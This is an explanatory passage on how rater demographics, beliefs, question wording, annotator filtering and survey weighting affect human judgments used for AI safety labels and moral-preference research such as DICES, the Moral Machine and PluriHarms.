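Groups can differ much more over a particular piece of text. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait. Seventy percent of Black raters judged the conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of white raters. Women and men differed by only 6 percentage points.

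The conversation comes from DICES, a dataset built to measure such disagreements. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 Americans judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 for poor work, leaving 104, including 23 Black and 25 white raters. Each rater answered 16 questions about every conversation, such as whether it could cause harm or contained misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. Most datasets have three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups on a single conversation.

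The lynching example is extreme, and Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration. They also analysed 1,340 conversations rated by 252 people in the United States and India. Across all of these, neither race nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to give an answer other than "safe". Averaging all women, or all Asian raters, would hide these differences. The researchers also report a strong effect of age, but their text and a figure caption give opposite directions for it. Such narrow groups are also small. DICES has nine Asian women among its 104 American raters, so one or two unusual people could change the result.

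Another way to find groups that matter is to ask whether their members agree with one another more than with outsiders. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, divide agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. For Latino and Latina raters in DICES, this gives:

agreement within the group ÷ agreement with outsiders = 0.215 ÷ 0.189 = 1.14

A score of 1 means that members of a group agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. White men scored highest, at 1.26, largely because they rated conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. Asian women scored 0.54, meaning they agreed with outsiders almost twice as much as with each other, so a developer would be wrong to treat them as a group with shared views. Age and gender alone made no significant difference.

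Aroyo and colleagues also found that a safety expert's label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34 percent of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases, the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe". A company that replaced its specialists with a mixed crowd would therefore get noticeably more lenient labels, even if it balanced the crowd carefully.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison across the world in *D3CODE*, recruiting 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions to rate how offensive social media comments were. The comments were in English and all the participants reported reading it well, so the sample may have been less typical of some countries than of others. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their measure to the same data. Sub-Saharan Africa scored 1.36, North America 1.31, Western Europe 1.22 and East Asia 1.00.

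Those ratios do not show how little people agreed overall. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with people elsewhere. Region made a measurable difference, but most of the disagreement was between people from the same region.

Comments that mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation divided the regions most. One comment blamed feminism for transgender athletes. Most raters from North America, Latin America, Oceania and Arab countries found it offensive, while most from Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia and the Indian region did not. A developer who assumed that Western countries think alike would not have predicted this split.

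Within the United States, groups' answers differ only modestly on average. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset from 1,484 people recruited to match the US population on sex, age and race. For one task, 262 of them rated Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive), and Pei and Jurgens compared groups' ratings of the same comments.

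- Black participants rated comments 0.29 points higher than white participants did.
- People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults did.
- Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did people with different levels of education.

Some of the racial gap may come from how people use a rating scale. In a separate task, Black participants also rated the same emails as more polite, and a habit of choosing higher numbers would produce both results. The analysis accounted for differences between comments but not for some people being consistently harsher than others. Each person rated about 50 comments, so a few harsh or lenient people in a small group could create an apparent group difference.

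Pei and Jurgens found group differences even when the questions had correct answers. In a reading test, people with graduate degrees scored 0.06 higher than people with only a high school education, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer should respond to a gap like this by finding better readers or training the ones it has, because a more representative pool would only reproduce the population's mistakes.

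### Everyday advice

A more recent study, *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), found very little difference between groups. The researchers asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, what someone should do in 2,262 everyday dilemmas. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs must decide whether to admit this to an equally frightened team. Ten people judged each dilemma, and the researchers recorded how often they chose the action that displayed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness.

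Participants from England, the United States and elsewhere each chose the empathetic action 42 percent of the time. Men chose it 43 percent of the time and women 41 percent. Age groups differed most on empathy, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic action 47 percent of the time and those aged 45 to 54 choosing it 41 percent. Taubenfeld and colleagues describe the answers as consistent across all these groups.

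But these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, and opposite differences can cancel out. If younger people chose the empathetic action 30 points more often than older people in half of the dilemmas and 30 points less often in the other half, the two groups would have identical averages despite disagreeing sharply about every case. The figures therefore make it unlikely that any of these groups is generally more empathetic or assertive in its advice, but the groups might still advise the frightened manager differently. The figures also don't cover religion or politics, which might matter more than age for advice about family or work.

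### Predicting individuals from their group

Even when two groups have different average answers, a person's group may be a poor predictor of their answer. Treating a group's average as a description of each member is called the ecological fallacy.

Suppose 160 people, half from group A and half from group B, judge whether a comment is offensive. Some believe hate speech does serious harm and others don't.

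| | Group A (80 people) | Group B (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe hate speech does serious harm | 50, of whom 45 find the comment offensive | 30, of whom 27 find it offensive |
| Don't believe this | 30, of whom 3 find it offensive | 50, of whom 5 find it offensive |
| Total who find it offensive | 48 (60%) | 32 (40%) |

A 20-point gap between groups can distort the total. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B find a comment offensive. If each group is half of the population but A makes up 80 percent of the respondent pool, 56 percent of the pool will find the comment offensive, compared with 50 percent of the population.

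Someone who guessed "offensive" for everyone in A and "not offensive" for everyone in B would be right about only 96 of the 160 people, or 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss and 90 percent for guessing from people's beliefs about hate speech. People with the same belief answer alike in both groups, and the groups differ only because the belief is more common in A.

The example also shows why a developer can't represent a group by hiring one of its members. A person chosen at random from B would disagree with B's majority 40 percent of the time. The majority view among three randomly chosen people would still differ from B's about 35 percent of the time. Davani and colleagues had as few as three raters per region for some comments, so some comments that appeared to divide the regions may have split opinion almost evenly within every region.

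In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps predict annotators' answers. They trained a model to predict how each person would judge new comments, using toxicity ratings from 5,002 Americans who had each rated about 22 comments. They then added information about people's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they sorted people into random groups of the same sizes.

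The information made no significant difference. For women, the model scored 62.23 out of 100 without any groups, 62.25 with the real gender groups and 62.41 with random ones. However, the model had already learned from each person's earlier answers, which may reveal most of what gender or age could. Group membership might be more useful for predicting a new person's answers. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one trait at a time, so they could have missed combinations like those in DICES.

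### Beliefs compared with demographics

Some evidence supports the example's assumption that beliefs predict answers better than group membership does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American workers on Mechanical Turk to rate 15 posts, and measured their beliefs about race, free speech and the harm of hate speech. For posts that were prejudiced against Black people, the strongest predictor of offensiveness ratings was a scale of racist beliefs, which covered resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality. People who scored higher on this scale tended to find the posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), while people who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful tended to find them more offensive (0.45).

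Race and gender had much weaker effects. Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white participants 3.59. The researchers express this gap as a standardised difference of 0.30, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15 for two groups of equal size. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor accounts for:

- racist beliefs: 0.51² ≈ 26 percent
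- race: 0.15² ≈ 2 percent

The contrast arises partly because the scale and the rating measure closely related opinions. For example, one of the posts asked why there is no white history month, and someone who doesn't believe that racial inequality exists is unlikely to find that offensive. But Sap and colleagues got similar results in a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts. Beliefs about race and hate speech predicted the ratings of prejudiced posts, while race, gender and politics were not among the significant predictors.

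Conservative participants were less likely than liberal ones to find prejudiced posts offensive, but more likely to object to vulgar language and to posts in African American English. A developer therefore can't correct for a conservative or liberal pool by making all its labels stricter or more lenient.

General moral values seem to predict people's judgements less well than beliefs about the subject do. Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on values such as loyalty, equality and respect for authority, and grouped those with similar answers into six clusters. On Prabhakaran and colleagues' measure, one cluster scored 1.46, higher than any region, but another scored only 0.75 and the rest were close to 1. Six of the eight regions scored about 1.15 or more, so region was a more reliable guide than moral values to whether people would judge comments alike.

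### Which questions divide people

We can compare these findings using the formula for error. The last column below assumes that the pool contains only the two groups listed and that one is over-represented by 20 percentage points.

| Question | Groups | Difference between them | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a car should spare | Men and women | Under 10 points | Under 2 points |
| Whether to choose the empathetic action | Ages 18–34 and 45–54 | 6 points | 1.2 points |
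| How offensive Reddit comments are, from 1 to 5 | Black and white Americans | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Whether the lynching conversation is unsafe | Black and white Americans | 34 points | 6.8 points |

The first three rows are averages over many cases, so a moderately skewed American pool would distort them little. The fourth is a single case about violence against one of the groups. A developer measuring how offensive a website's comments are overall can tolerate a skew that would be unacceptable for deciding how a chatbot should talk about lynching. The risk is greatest on questions where a missing group has experience that the rest of the pool lacks, and there may be too few of these questions to affect an average.

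Differences between countries are harder to dismiss because they also appear in averages over many dilemmas. Respondents in one country may rank the options in the same order as people elsewhere, as they did in the trolley problems, but the share of them who accept each option is a poor guide to the share elsewhere.

Specific beliefs predict people's judgments of offensive text better than race or gender does. A pool of respondents can therefore match the census on race and gender but still contain too many people who think hate speech is harmless, just as the town's panel matched on age and sex but had too many daily chatbot users.

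## How much answers depend on the question

The form of a question can matter more than who answers it. The strongest evidence is an experiment in which two psychologists added one option to a question similar to the Moral Machine's, and answers shifted by more than 80 percentage points. By comparison, correcting for the excess of men among the Moral Machine's respondents would probably have shifted its results by no more than about 2 points.

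Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, started from the fact that visitors to the site had to choose which of two groups would die, so anyone who thought a car should ignore gender had no way to say so.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Bigman and Gray recruited 3,003 people through Prolific, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. They loosened the age quotas after a few days and ended up short of older Americans. They then excluded 647 people who failed at least one of three attention checks, which left 1,174 Americans and 1,178 Britons. They call these samples "quasi-representative". The "quasi" is fair, because they dropped more than a fifth of the participants after balancing the samples.

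Bigman and Gray asked participants eight questions about how to program a self-driving car, one for each of the Moral Machine's attributes except humans versus pets. They randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. In the first, 1,129 people had to choose which group the car should kill, such as children or elderly people. In the second, 1,223 people could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

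When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent saved the women. But 97.9 percent chose equal treatment when that was an option, so at most 2.1 percent still chose to save women, a drop of at least 85.6 percentage points. Respondents were randomly assigned to a version of the question, so differences between them can't explain a drop that large.

Equal treatment was also the most common answer to six of the other seven questions, including age, where about 80 percent chose it. The exception was the number of lives, where most people still wanted the car to save the larger group.

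The two sets of answers are compatible. People who think gender shouldn't matter must still choose when given only two options, and a slight inclination is enough to decide their answer. If most people share that inclination, a forced choice produces a large majority for a policy that hardly anyone wants. Bigman and Gray argue similarly that a forced choice between Black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but that this wouldn't mean people want cars that discriminate by race.

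The equal-treatment option may have appealed to people partly because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray therefore gave 843 Americans the option of a car that would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) and social status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now wanted it to spare the law-abiding.

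A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One car's decisions depended only on the situation, such as how many people it could save, while the other's also depended on characteristics such as people's age, gender and status. Participants chose the first car 89.9 percent of the time. Both follow-up studies used convenience samples from Mechanical Turk, so their percentages are less reliable estimates of public opinion.

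### What the forced choices show about sampling

Bigman and Gray report that the results of their forced-choice version closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, even though they recruited people differently and balanced them on three characteristics. It is therefore unlikely that the Moral Machine's results point the way they do only because the site's visitors were mostly young men.

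The match is better on which side people favoured than on how strongly they favoured it. On the scale the Moral Machine team used, the result for gender would be:

share saving women − share saving men = 0.877 − 0.123 = 0.75

That is well above the site's figure of 0.49 for age, one of its three strongest preferences. The site found only a weak preference for women. The format probably explains much of the gap. Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, while the Moral Machine's drawings also varied other things that could outweigh it, such as whether the car had to swerve.

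The check also covers only two Western, English-speaking countries, so it doesn't help much in judging the site's results elsewhere, especially where few people read English. Prolific's members are online volunteers too, so the two samples could share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

### The Moral Machine team's reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), published in the same journal, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but they dispute that Bigman and Gray's method is better.

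The team points out that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have chosen on some other basis. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. It wasn't, which is good evidence that visitors used age when they chose, but weaker evidence that they would want a rule requiring cars to use it. The team also concedes that nobody could state a preference for equality directly.

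The team's second objection is to the wording. In Bigman and Gray's main study, the first two options mention killing, but the third, equal treatment, has only pleasant associations. The team suggests that the third option could just as accurately say the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". They note that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions when Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study. The change of respondents could explain some of that fall, since the main study used balanced samples from two countries and the second used American volunteers from Mechanical Turk. Equal treatment also kept its majority on gender, fitness and status.

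Awad and colleagues then present unpublished data from the site. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could open a page with nine sliders, one for each attribute. The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and visitors could leave it in the middle to express a preference for equality. The team analysed the final slider positions of 585,531 users and found that they clearly differed from the dilemma answers only for social status. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but most often chose equality on the sliders.

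| Attribute | Moral Machine dilemmas | Bigman and Gray, with an equal option | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly favoured the larger group | Save more | Save more |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Equal | Save the young |
| Obeying the law | Strongly favoured the lawful | Equal in the first study, save the lawful in the second | Save the lawful |
| Social status | Favoured high status | Equal | Equal |
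| Gender | Weakly favoured women | Equal | Equal |
| Fitness | Weakly favoured the fit | Equal | Equal |

*The last two columns give the most common answer.*

The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people usually chose equality for gender, fitness and status when they had that option, and that people wanted to save more lives. Their main remaining disagreement is about age.

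The sliders can't settle it. Their users were a subset of the same self-selected visitors, those who chose to open the page. The site also set each slider's starting position to a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on the dilemmas they had just answered. Someone who had mostly spared the young therefore found the age slider already set towards the young and had to move it to express a preference for equality.

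More than 99 percent of users moved at least one slider, but only about a third (190,862 people) moved the slider for one particular attribute. The team repeated the analysis with only those who had moved each slider and found the same pattern. This is a stronger test, but a slider's starting position can still influence people who move it.

### A representative survey in Sweden

In *Should it stay, or swerve?*, Habla, Kataria and colleagues (2024) present their survey of Swedish adults as free of the self-selection that may affect the Moral Machine. They invited 2,500 members of a University of Gothenburg panel, stratified by sex, age and education. Of these, 1,317 answered at least one of ten dilemmas, making 12,815 decisions. The respondents also resembled the Swedish population on several other measures, such as the share with a driving licence.

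Habla and colleagues asked people to consider a rock falling in front of a self-driving car. The car can either continue and hit the rock, killing its passengers, or swerve and kill the people on a pedestrian crossing. Each group had between one and five people. They asked respondents to judge as impartial spectators and randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the survey.

| Version | Share of choices that spared the pedestrians |
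|---|---|
| Adults crossing legally | 78% |
| Adults crossing on a red light | 61% |
| Ten-year-old children crossing legally | 89% |

The 78 percent looks very different from the weak preference for pedestrians in the Moral Machine data, but the difference doesn't show that a representative sample cares much more about pedestrians than the website's visitors did. In the Swedish survey, sparing the pedestrians always meant staying on course, so a respondent who just didn't want the car to swerve would have given the same answer as one who cared most about pedestrians.

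The Moral Machine varied whether the car would kill pedestrians or passengers separately from whether it stayed on course or swerved. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* reproduces one of its dilemmas, in which staying on course kills the pedestrians and swerving kills the passengers. Across many cases, the site's team could estimate the preference for sparing pedestrians independently of the preference for staying on course, and both were weak.

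Habla and colleagues recognise the problem and fitted a statistical model to the Swedish choices. For adults crossing legally, the average respondent valued one more pedestrian at about the same as one more passenger, but needed to save 4.4 passengers before a swerve that killed one pedestrian became acceptable:

1.05 passengers for the pedestrian's life + 3.33 passengers for everything else that favours going straight = 4.38

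Habla and colleagues call the 3.33 "swerve aversion", but acknowledge it could have several causes. Respondents may think that the car brought the danger, that actively redirecting it is wrong, or that pedestrians deserve special protection. Without a version in which going straight kills the pedestrians, the survey can't separate these causes.

Other research suggests that swerving may not be the main reason. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in the United States and Denmark, one of which changed the car's default path. According to Habla and colleagues, this didn't change people's decisions, but their decisions did depend on whether they imagined themselves as bystanders or as involved in the crash.

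The survey is better evidence of how much the case itself matters. Answers varied by 28 points depending on who was crossing and whether they had a green light. A respondent's sex, age, income and education did not significantly predict whether they chose to save the larger group. Unlike an added option or friendlier wording, a red light is a fact that people may reasonably take into account.

The survey also bears on the dispute about age. Each respondent saw only one version, so nobody had to say outright that children matter more than adults. People who ignored age would have given similar answers to the first and third versions, but the share sparing the pedestrians rose by 11 percentage points when the pedestrians were children. Habla and colleagues conclude that the public thinks cars should consider age, which contradicts the German ethics commission's position. Respondents could leave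 a dilemma blank, but they couldn't ask for a rule that ignored age, so Bigman and Gray's criticism applies here too.

### Asking about text

The layout of a form can change how people judge a piece of text. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 Americans label the same 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using the same definitions but one of five randomly assigned layouts. People who saw both questions on one screen labelled 26.8 percent of tweets as hate speech. Those who labelled all their tweets for hate speech before starting on offensive language labelled 33.5 percent as hate speech. A company that measured hate speech in two countries, using a different form in each, could mistake the effect of the forms for a cultural difference.

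Like Bigman and Gray, chatbot developers have to decide whether raters may decline to choose. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference (2025)*, an open dataset of people's preferences between replies, require annotators to state a preference unless both replies have egregious faults, in which case they may reject both. Chatbot Arena lets visitors declare a tie, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough? (2026)* finds that they do so in 11.4 percent of votes for the median pair of models and 21.1 percent when the models are closely matched. A form that doesn't allow ties would record those visitors' indifference as a preference.

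Researchers can also use the question to steer people on purpose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of clips from a simple driving game. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. In some tests, changing only the question shifted which clip people preferred. The researchers see this as useful because a learning algorithm works better when people answer in the way it assumes. The clips showed sequences of moves, so the effect may be smaller for single chatbot replies.

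### People with no settled view

All these effects are easier to understand if some respondents have no fixed opinion to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply decades of survey research on this problem to AI training data. They start from political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated the same political questions months later. An answer from someone with no settled view on the question is called a non-attitude.

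Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, the answers people give when they have no opinion, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference carries some information, so a developer can reasonably train on the weak preference of someone who chooses the same reply in three situations out of four. Non-attitudes carry no information about preferences, so even a perfectly representative sample of people with no opinion would only give a precise measure of what they say when they have to answer.

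A single answer doesn't show which kind it is, so the researchers propose four tests:

- asking the same question again later
- asking an equivalent question in different words
- reversing the order of the options
- checking whether answers to related questions fit together

None of them would detect people who consistently understand a word differently. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may always take it to mean comforting. Both would pass, although they are answering different questions.

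In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling (2026)*, ten people compared the same pairs of replies from recent chatbots twice, three days apart. They preferred the same reply both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Random clicking would have matched at most about half the time. People repeated their choice 73.9 percent of the time when they had first rated a reply "much better", compared with 58.6 percent when they had rated it "slightly better". With so few people these figures are rough, but they suggest that strong preferences are more reliable than slight ones.

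Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar evidence in existing data and found 44 cases in PRISM where a participant scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. One participant rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show that most of PRISM's answers are non-attitudes. The researchers' estimates of how often participants scored similar material inconsistently range from 20 to 55 percent, depending on which pairs they count. Participants also saw several replies together, so they may have given a greeting 100 beside weak alternatives and 10 beside strong ones.

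To test the effect of wording, the researchers used *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71 percent of the time and more than 30 points apart 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to one request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other. The researchers admit that calling two requests equivalent is a judgment, and only one of the two reactor requests mentioned ignoring alarms.

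### What the 18.6 percent measures

The details support a weaker claim than the paper's best-known result, which is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms requests. If that result is correct, deciding which annotators to trust could change nearly one safety label in five.

Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the researchers needed a substitute for repeat answers. They grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated:

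inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme ÷ average variance of random sets of that person's scores

A low ratio means that someone gives similar scores to requests on the same theme. But PluriHarms includes mild, borderline and serious requests by design, so a careful person's scores within a theme should often vary. Suppose two people rate the same five requests, and for each person, random sets of five of their scores have an average variance of 1,000.

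| | Scores, from mildest to most serious request | Average | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 | 94 | 17.5 | 0.02 |
| Rater B | 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 1,000 | 1.00 |

By this measure, A is very consistent and B is no better than random, even though B's scores follow the seriousness of the requests perfectly. Removing B would raise the average score from 72 to 94. A similar effect may partly explain why the more consistent half of annotators gave scores 13 points higher than the other half. The researchers take this gap to mean that unstable judgments are more permissive, but some of the less consistent annotators may have distinguished between mild and serious requests.

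To count the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from the whole pool, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, or 11 percent. Using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. The headline figure of 18.7 percent appears to combine the two counts, for a total of 28, but a developer who removed the less consistent half would see only the 17 changes.

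Some of those 17 might have flipped anyway, because PluriHarms contains many borderline requests, where a small change in the pool can tip a majority. The researchers didn't compare their results with randomly chosen halves. They also say it remains an open question whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Whom a filter removes

Removing inconsistent annotators need not change a pool's demographics. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, race, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the differences in how inconsistent annotators were. The half of the PluriHarms annotators kept after filtering could therefore have much the same demographics as the original pool but judge harm more strictly.

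Filtering annotators by how much they disagree with others is even riskier. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filtering methods on DICES and a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, because earlier researchers had already identified the careless annotators in both. The methods often removed people who disagreed instead of the careless ones. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of annotators. Removing more moved the average labels further from those of the genuine annotators.

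The methods failed partly because they assume that careless people click at random. Most of the careless annotators looked much like everyone else, and the ones who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly. Someone who always clicks "no" agrees with the majority whenever most people say no, and can score better than a thoughtful dissenter. *ARTICLE (2024)* therefore proposes judging annotators by whether their own answers are consistent, which would keep a dissenter who holds a steady view.

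But self-consistency has a drawback when the data are supposed to describe a population. Suppose a survey asks 100 representative people whether a chatbot should joke about religion. Thirty firmly say yes, 10 firmly say no, and 60 have no settled view and split evenly when they have to answer.

| | Yes | No | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Only people with settled views | 30 | 10 | 75% |

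The first result counts 60 guesses as opinions. The second is based on a minority with firm views but treats them as the whole population. Neither result shows that most people had no settled view, which might be the most useful thing for the developer to know.

A developer could find out how many annotators are undecided by offering a "no opinion" option and repeating some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would add about $250. Unless the annotators are only applying a company's rule, the developer should keep those who answer inconsistently in the sample and report how many were undecided.

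## What weighting can and cannot repair

After deciding whose answers to keep, a developer can still change how much each answer counts. If young men are a third of the respondents but only a sixth of the population, each young man's answer can count half as much. Post-stratification does this for every demographic group, or cell, so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the target population. It costs little and needs no new respondents.

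### The Moral Machine's American check

Awad and colleagues tried weighting for one country, the United States. They compared the American visitors who had filled in the optional survey with the American Community Survey, a Census Bureau survey whose 2012–2016 data contain 15 million records. They then corrected in four steps for the excess of men and young people.

1. They sorted people by age (six bands), gender (two), income (five levels) and education (five levels). This gives 6 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 300 cells.
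2. They worked out each cell's share of the visitors and its share of the census data. The visitors filled only 280 cells. The team discarded the other 20, which covered less than 4 percent of the census data.
3. They divided each cell's census share by its share of the visitors. A cell with 2 percent of the population and 1 percent of the visitors would get a weight of 2.
4. They calculated the nine preferences again, using these weights.

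Weighting barely changed most results. Awad and colleagues report that the direction and order of the effects stayed the same except for the preference for pedestrians over passengers, which was the second smallest of the nine effects.

The check is good evidence that the excess of young men did little to distort the results. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of skew, because the team could use only characteristics recorded in both the site's survey and the census data. The survey also asked about religion, politics and attitudes to machine intelligence, but the census data had no matching figures.

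### What the weights assume

Suppose a sample is 72 percent men and 28 percent women, drawn from a population with equal numbers of each. In the sample, 60 percent of the men and 70 percent of the women choose option A.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample | 72% | 28% |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.69 | 1.79 |
| Choose A in the sample | 60% | 70% |

raw result = 0.72 × 60 + 0.28 × 70 = 62.8 percent

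weighted result = 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 70 = 65 percent

Now suppose that the women who took part are less keen on A than other women, and that 80 percent of all women would choose it. If the men who took part are typical, the true figure for men and women together is 70 percent. Weighting has removed 2.2 points of a 7.2-point error, because it corrected for the shortage of women in the sample but not for how they differ from other women. The sample would look the same if the true figure were 65 percent.

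Like quotas, post-stratification therefore works only if the people in a cell who took part resemble those who didn't. Awad and colleagues call this "a strong assumption" and cite it as one reason they left the worldwide results unweighted.

When the assumption holds for the right characteristic, weighting can work perfectly. In the hypothetical town, weighting by age and sex would leave the panel's 67.5 percent unchanged. But if daily chatbot users count for 20 percent of the panel, as they do in the town, the result is:

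0.20 × 80 + 0.80 × 30 = 40 percent

This answer is right because the panel's daily users thought like the town's other daily users, and the same was true of everyone else. To get it, the developer would have had to ask panel members how often they used a chatbot and know from a better source how common daily use was in the town.

The correction also has a price. Only 40 of the 160 panel members don't use a chatbot daily, and their answers now determine four-fifths of the result. A standard formula, for weights that average 1, shows how much precision this costs:

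effective sample size = number of respondents ÷ (1 + variance of the weights) = 160 ÷ 2.61 ≈ 61

The weighted result is right on average, but its random error is about as large as if the developer had asked only 61 people.

### A small skew in a very large sample

With hundreds of thousands of respondents, a developer can afford to lose some precision. The bigger danger is whatever skew remains. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample's average:

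error = ρ × √((N − n) / n) × σ

- ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between taking part and giving a particular answer. It is 0 if people's answers have nothing to do with whether they take part.
- N is the number of people in the population and n is the number in the sample.
- σ is the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of how much they vary. For a yes-or-no question that splits the population evenly, it is 0.5.

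The formula follows from algebra alone and holds however the sample was obtained. It assumes that people's recorded answers are accurate, so any distortion from question wording is an additional error.

The Moral Machine's largest national sample had 448,125 people. Suppose they came from a population of 250 million, roughly the number of adults in the United States, and that this population is evenly split on some question. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.005, which is only an assumption because no one has measured it for the Moral Machine.

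error = 0.005 × √((250,000,000 − 448,125) / 448,125) × 0.5 = 0.005 × 23.6 × 0.5 = 0.059

The sample would show 55.9 percent in favour when the truth is 50 percent. The usual margin of error for a sample this large is about 0.15 percentage points, so anyone who relied on it would be badly overconfident. Meng also derives the size of the simple random sample that would typically be as far out:

(n / (N − n)) ÷ ρ² = 0.0018 ÷ 0.000025 ≈ 72 people

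A correlation of 0.005 is large for something as rare as visiting one website. In this example, it means about 20 in every 10,000 people who would say yes took part, compared with about 16 in every 10,000 who would say no. A game about driverless cars could easily attract people that unevenly. Random selection would typically keep the correlation to around 0.00006 in a population of this size.

The estimate of 72 depends heavily on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.001, the same sample would be about as accurate as 1,800 random respondents. Researchers can't measure the correlation from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. They also need to know the true answer from another source. Meng compared a large online survey with the results of the 2016 US presidential election and found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump.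 At that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 percent of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as answers from 400 people chosen at random.

More data would help if they covered nearly everyone. A statistics blog post, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), points out that a sample of 99 percent of the population would have almost no error even if its collection was somewhat biased. Short of that, as Meng argues, larger datasets make us more confident in wrong conclusions.

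Meng also extends the formula to weighted samples. Weights help when they lower the correlation enough to outweigh the loss of precision. But he thinks weights are unlikely to lower it to the level that random selection guarantees, because nobody knows exactly how likely each person was to take part.

### The vaccine surveys

Most moral questions have no official count to check a survey against, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did record how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the CDC's figures with three online surveys weighted to match the adult population.

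| Survey | Respondents | Main characteristics used for weighting | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Age, gender, state | 17 points too high |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Age, sex, state, education, race, household size | 14 points too high |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a wave | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, politics | 4.2 points |

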